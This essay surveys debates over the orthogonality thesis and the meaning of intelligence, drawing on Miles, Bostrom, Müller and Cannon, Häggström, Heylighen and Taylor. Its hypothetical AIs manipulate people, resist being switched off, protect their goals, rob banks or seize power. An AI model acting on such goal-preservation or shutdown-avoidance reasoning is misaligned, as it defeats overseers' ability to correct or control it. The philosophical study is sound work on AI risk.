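Miles's viewers made the same complaint. Some said the machine itself was stupid, because a highly intelligent system would have complex goals or choose its own. Others said a superintelligence would be better than humans at moral reasoning, so if it decided to kill everyone, that must be right. Miles replied to both groups in a 2018 video.

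Miles began with Hume's distinction between "is" statements, which describe the world, and "ought" statements, which say how it should be. The argument "It's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" is missing a premise. Snow implies only that it is cold, and cold implies only that someone without a coat may freeze. However many facts are added, the conclusion also requires another "ought", such as that the person ought to stay alive.

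Miles then defined an agent's intelligence as its effectiveness in pursuing its goals. In practice, he said, this means having an accurate model of the world and using it to predict the results of each possible action. Modeling the world and predicting results are both "is" questions. The agent's goals act as its "ought" statements, and it combines the two to decide what to do.

He used this definition to explain stupidity. A belief is stupid if it conflicts with the evidence, as when someone looks out at a snowman and concludes that the day is warm and sunny. An action is stupid only in relation to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid for someone who hopes to sunbathe, but sensible for someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. The same is true of instrumental goals. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town, though it might be a good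 way to have fun.

Final goals, which Miles calls terminal goals, cannot be stupid in this sense because there is nothing further to judge them against. Stamp collecting looks stupid to people because it would do little for what they want, and human concerns would look just as stupid to the machine because they produce few stamps. Miles agreed with his viewers that an intelligent agent must be able to choose its instrumental goals, but he did not think it would choose new final goals. He compared doing so to willingly taking a pill that makes you want to murder your children.

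Miles replied to viewers who expected moral reasoning to restrain such a machine that understanding morality is different from wanting to act on it. His stamp collector understands human ethics perfectly but uses that knowledge only to manipulate people into helping it get stamps. If it killed everyone, we would learn that its builders had made a mistake, but nothing about morality.

This answers anyone who thinks moral knowledge automatically produces good behaviour. It is less effective against philosophers who think nobody fully understands a moral truth without being moved by it. They would say the machine knows what humans call wrong, but not what is wrong. Bostrom's version is more cautious, because he allowed that such an agent might lack full moral understanding.

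### Two meanings of intelligence

Miles's account contains two definitions of intelligence: success at achieving goals and skill at answering factual questions. He expected the two to go together in practice, but they don't have to. Armstrong's oracle, for example, has enormous factual skill but achieves nothing by itself, while a dictator may achieve a great deal with only moderate factual skill.

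In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He pointed out that physicists, who are better with abstract concepts, do not run the world. Power depends more on authority and on other people's willingness to cooperate.

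Like Hanson's objection about wealth, this counts against measuring intelligence by raw success. It doesn't affect the claim that goals can vary, since Stalin's power is no evidence that powerful people must share his aims. But it weakens the inference that factual skill makes a machine dangerous. A machine could predict the consequences of its actions better than any human and still fail to get many stamps because it has no money, allies or access to a printing press. One reader of Patel's post replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, and run thousands of cooperating copies of itself. That is possible, but the AI would need more than skill at "is" questions.

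Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also popularised the definition. In an interview for Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, he called intelligence "our ability to accomplish complex goals". The stamp collector can still count as intelligent under this wording, because "complex" describes what an agent is able to do rather than its final goal, and taking over the world's printing industry would be complex enough. Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, a summary of his appearance on the podcast Theories of Everything, reproduces an episode description that also equates intelligence with "goal-achieving behavior". According to the summary, he told the host that intelligence is independent of any particular goal, and cited Bostrom's thesis and the example of Hitler.

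Armstrong had similarly listed scientists ranging in character from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton. These examples are good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee decency in humans. They are weaker evidence that an intelligent machine could have the goal of making paperclips or collecting stamps, because even the worst people have recognisably human motives.

### What the is–ought gap leaves open

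Bostrom and Miles both drew on Hume, but on different ideas. Bostrom discussed a theory of motivation in which beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Miles used the is–ought gap, the idea that statements about what is the case do not logically imply statements about what ought to be. The stamp collector could therefore learn every fact and still be unable to deduce either that it ought to stop or that it ought to carry on. Whether it will carry on is a factual question about how the machine works, so "this machine will still want stamps next year" is an "is" statement.

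Wants can also change without any deduction from facts to values, and Hume's gap does not prevent such changes. Bostrom mentioned people who decide to have a child while expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. They end up with a new final goal. Training that improves a neural network's predictions can also change what the network tends to pursue.

Miles also argued that an agent has reason to protect its terminal goals. The stamp collector can predict that losing interest in stamps would lead to fewer stamps, so it will try to avoid this. The argument is sound, but only for changes that the agent foresees and can prevent. Miles also said that if an agent rationally wants to change one of its goals, that goal wasn't terminal. This makes it true by definition that an agent never rationally wants to change a terminal goal, so we can't infer from it how stable a real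 machine's goals would be.

### "But you're still dead"

Some viewers rejected Miles's definition and said that true intelligence requires complex goals. He replied that they could use words however they liked, but he was using "intelligence" as a technical term. He said that "you're still dead" if the machine outwits everyone who tries to switch it off and turns the world into stamps, even if you call it unintelligent.

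*Playing Taboo with Intelligence* applies the same approach to the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. Albert says it does, meaning that the air vibrates, while Barry says it doesn't, meaning that nobody has the experience of hearing it. Once they stop using the word "sound", they no longer disagree.

But Albert and Barry already agree on what happens in the forest. Miles's reply works equally well on a viewer who accepts that the machine could outwit humanity and objects only to the word "intelligent", but not on one who doubts that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would keep collecting stamps as its goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes this second view as the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal and reject it as stupid. Someone who believes this thinks the deadly machine could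 not exist, so the reply "you're still dead" assumes what they deny.

Miles also asked how good the machine would have to be at predicting the effects of data packets before it suddenly began to care about feeding the hungry. Armstrong had quoted an online commenter who asked the same about a chess computer. Better prediction would clearly never change the goal of the device in Hay's story, because its complete design is known and contains nothing that could change the goal. But nobody could build that device, because it has to examine every possible sequence of data it could send. Even at one bit per second, the number of possible sequences in a year would be about nine and a half million digits long. A real machine would need shortcuts, such as learning from experience and choosing which possibilities to examine. The case for a real stamp collector therefore depends on whether a machine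 can use such shortcuts and keep its goal. Armstrong's oracle is better evidence that it can than the definition is.

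## Critics of the definition and the replies to them, 2018–2026

The simplest objection is that the definition makes the orthogonality thesis true by stipulation. If intelligence means skill at reaching any goal, then no goal can count against an agent's intelligence, and the thesis gives us no information about minds.

The definition rules out one objection to the thesis, that wanting paperclips is itself unintelligent. But it doesn't establish the thesis's further claim that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any goal. Similarly, if a bridge's strength is defined as the load it can carry, the definition leaves out what the bridge is made of, but it doesn't follow that a strong bridge could be built from any material.

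The definition alone does not imply the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less" because it has exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid. The definition treats this goal like any other, so there would be no such exceptions if the thesis followed from the definition alone.

Arbital describes the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The weak form of the thesis says that some possible agent pursues paperclips for their own sake. The strong form says that such an agent could be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were paid. The definition leaves open two ways the strong form could be false. The agent might have to be bad at reflection to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless,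 a defect that paid workers would not need, or paperclips might be an unusually hard goal to stay committed to.

Some philosophers prefer a "thick" definition, in which having reasonable ends is part of intelligence. This makes the thesis false by definition, because a paperclip maximiser doesn't count as intelligent, whatever it can do. Arbital replies, much as Miles did, that the choice of word doesn't change what a very powerful agent does.

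### Three senses of intelligence

Other critics accept the narrow definition but say people who warn about AI don't stick to it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a December 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do. The second is a single measurable quantity, similar to IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which Bostrom uses for the orthogonality thesis.

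The post then rates how plausible four steps in Bostrom's argument are under each meaning. The "superpowers" are abilities such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Rapid self-improvement | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | No change of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human range of tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Single quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
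| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

The ratings are subjective, but under them no single meaning of "intelligence" makes every step likely. The post argues that Bostrom needs the broad meaning to explain the AI's superpowers and the narrow one to explain its absurd goals.

Some of the ratings are doubtful. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to be good at reaching goals in a wide range of environments. Many of these would require skill in dealing with people, so the narrow meaning is less narrow than it appears in the table. According to the post, it is also extraordinarily unlikely that an agent could write poetry, ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own goals, yet want only paperclips. One reader replied that people with a talent for moral philosophy have held appalling aims, and that reflecting on life often does little to change what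 someone wants. Like Armstrong's list of scientists, this is evidence only about humans.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, made a more careful version of this charge in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduced the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

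They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about control, it must mean general intelligence, the full human range of cognitive abilities taken to a higher level, while in the thesis it must mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. The two premises therefore cannot be combined in one argument. Calling instrumental intelligence a part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold only for that part.

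Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, a superintelligence has every human ability, including the ability to reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide to stop, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon then consider the case where both premises concern instrumental intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo already plays at a superhuman level and endangers nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and recognize, for example, that it needs a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up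 a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view as a general does would stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, avoid being switched off, or kill everyone to improve its chances. But it apparently cannot work out that stabbing people hurts them and so should be avoided, that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first set of conclusions but not the second.

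The orthogonality thesis doesn't require a superintelligence to be incapable of moral thought, though this is a good objection to anyone who imagines one that is. Müller and Cannon overstate the thesis when they say it denies "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", because an agent could reflect on its goal at length and keep it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that critics who tie intelligence to moral reasoning have misunderstood the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

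The critics are right, however, that the narrow definition doesn't show that a generally intelligent agent would keep a strange goal. Armstrong's oracle example is more useful on this point, because the oracle could be excellent at moral philosophy as well as engineering, and the paperclip-making AI that consults it would still ask only about paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also considered two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better goal by reflecting. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The other is that an AI might see that its goal is wrong but lack any motivation to change it. They say this would make the thesis unnecessary, but that seems mistaken, because a brilliant agent that knowingly pursues a bad goal is an example of what is possible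 according to the thesis.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because he could think of no aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing the two would be the number of paperclips. Like Miles's stamp collector, it would therefore normally keep its goal.

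He described one situation in which the paperclip maximiser would switch goals. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Switching leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser switches. This is also a counterexample to Miles's claim that a goal an agent rationally wants to change was never terminal, because the maximiser wants paperclips for their own sake until it rewrites itself.

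Häggström then said of the Go example that AlphaGo+++ can consider any thought that a human can, but need not accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For an AI that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false.

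That works for "utility", which decision theorists define relative to an agent's preferences. It is less convincing for the thought that some things matter more than Go, which is naturally read as a claim about what matters, not about what the AI prefers. Häggström recognised the problem and considered what would happen if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, were correct. He conceded that his argument would fail if such truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

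The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström had answered that an AI that did so was never really a paperclip maximiser. This answer assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible, which was the point in dispute, and Häggström also conceded that it had "a bit of circularity to it". The same assumption limits his main argument, because even if all reasoning serves some goal, reasoning that starts out serving a goal might end up changing it.

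Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, and thinks the chance that it is true lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it. Even a perfectly moral AI might not spare us, because if morality means maximising pleasure, the AI would have a reason to turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

### Agents that rewrite their goals

The ultimatum belongs to a wider class of cases that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) had described in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. In one case, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice foresees that the AGI would gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. The AGI would do better if it visibly changed its goals so that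 it hated breaking promises.

An agent has reason to change its goals in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat it, and can let them see at least part of its new goals. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change its goals. One with a few strong rivals would probably change them somewhat. If competition is so fierce that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, the survivors might have nearly the same goals, and a former paperclip maximiser might give paperclips only a little weight.

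Miller and colleagues call this a violation of the thesis because an agent's intelligence affects whether it changes its goals. But they also say that their cases refute only the claim that a given level of intelligence and a given goal are compatible in every environment, not the weaker claim that the two are compatible in some environment. The weaker claim is closer to Bostrom's "could in principle". The pressure to change goals also doesn't come from insight into which goals are good, since an agent might equally make itself vengeful so that others believe its threats.

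### What definitions of AGI include

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), which compares definitions of AGI, recounts how Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel in 2002, when Goertzel needed a book title. Legg and Hutter later defined intelligence by the achievement of goals, but several influential definitions of AGI compare machines with people instead. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* assesses systems by what they can do on a range of non-physical tasks.

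Some definitions do rely on tests of achieving a goal. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark also tests whether an AI can achieve a goal.

The definitions of AGI based on human abilities give Müller and Cannon some support. A system with the full range of human abilities could reason about its own goals, so a route planner that accepts any destination is weak evidence of how such a system would behave. But we can't tell from a system's abilities what it will use them for. An AI could write an excellent essay on ethics without the essay affecting its own choices. Defining AGI by human abilities therefore doesn't make the orthogonality thesis false.

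Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to goal-neutral definitions because they regard intelligence as a concept that both describes and evaluates, like health. They reject the idea that it is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. The ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could also count as a form of intelligence. An AI with this ability might refuse a goal its designers gave it, and whether we want such machines is a question of values.

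This is a reasonable complaint about what researchers choose to build. It is less effective against the orthogonality thesis, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues equate with the instrumental view of intelligence. That view is about what "intelligence" should mean, while the thesis is about which agents could exist. Even if we adopt the broader meaning, an agent might be able to tell which goals are worthwhile and still pursue others.

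*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the definition and uses "wisdom" for the questioning of goals. This avoids an argument over the word "intelligence", and the paper correctly points out that defining AGI by its capabilities doesn't imply that it will be wise. But one of its reasons for separating intelligence from wisdom is that the orthogonality thesis would otherwise be false. This reason won't persuade anyone who thinks that enough intelligence brings wisdom, because they already think the thesis is false.

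### Values as a condition of intelligence

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence cannot work without values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he points out that animals evolved to notice what matters for their survival. For example, the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous.

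An agent with no such filter would have too many options to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess can go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Heylighen thinks that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this problem by absorbing human values and knowledge from their training text. If someone asks such a model to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose using people as raw material, because that is not a plausible continuation of the conversation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

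The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to judge what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. AlphaGo learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and needed no human morality to do so. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need a good sense of which steps lead to paperclips.

The point about language models is stronger, though it applies to only one kind of AI. Human writing also includes propaganda, fraud and crime fiction, so a model that predicts it well has to learn how people with bad aims think. Heylighen accepts that models need further training to refuse harmful requests. He also warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous. In effect, he accepts that intelligence can be combined with such values, and his remaining claim is that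 today's language models are unlikely to have them.

### Possible, likely and in between

The thesis is only that unusual combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If nearly all developers want well-behaved AI, and it is no harder to build than any other kind, then most capable systems will be well behaved even if the thesis is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly takes the thesis to mean only that a system's intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. The fear that AI will seek power also depends on the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to do so, and nobody has yet found a satisfactory general proof of that claim.

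In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

One of Taylor's arguments is that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose someone thinks rain is 50% likely, and that carrying an umbrella gains them 4 points if it rains and loses them 3 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so they take it. Someone else thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds but cares half as much about staying dry. Their expected gain is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so they take it too. In general, an agent can become more convinced of something and care correspondingly less about it without ever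 acting differently. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor doubts that it leaves values untouched. But her argument shows only that an observer can't always separate the two, and an engineer who programs them separately already knows which is which.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is better. We express goals in terms of the things we think exist, and a more intelligent agent may think about the world very differently. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a human office worker but perhaps not for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts. A change of concepts need not destroy a goal, since people who learn that paperclips are made of atoms can still count them. But if some goals are harder to translate than others, they are also harder to combine with high intelligence,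 which would contradict the strong form of the thesis. The weak form could still hold for any goal that an agent can translate.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the positions between the extremes could be pictured by imagining an AI that revises its final goal repeatedly until it settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal, while if the Tall Order is right, it could settle on only one. The number of possible goals might also lie somewhere in between, in which case designers could not choose just any lasting goal for a superintelligence. They would have to find out which of the available goals are acceptable and start the AI close enough to an acceptable one.
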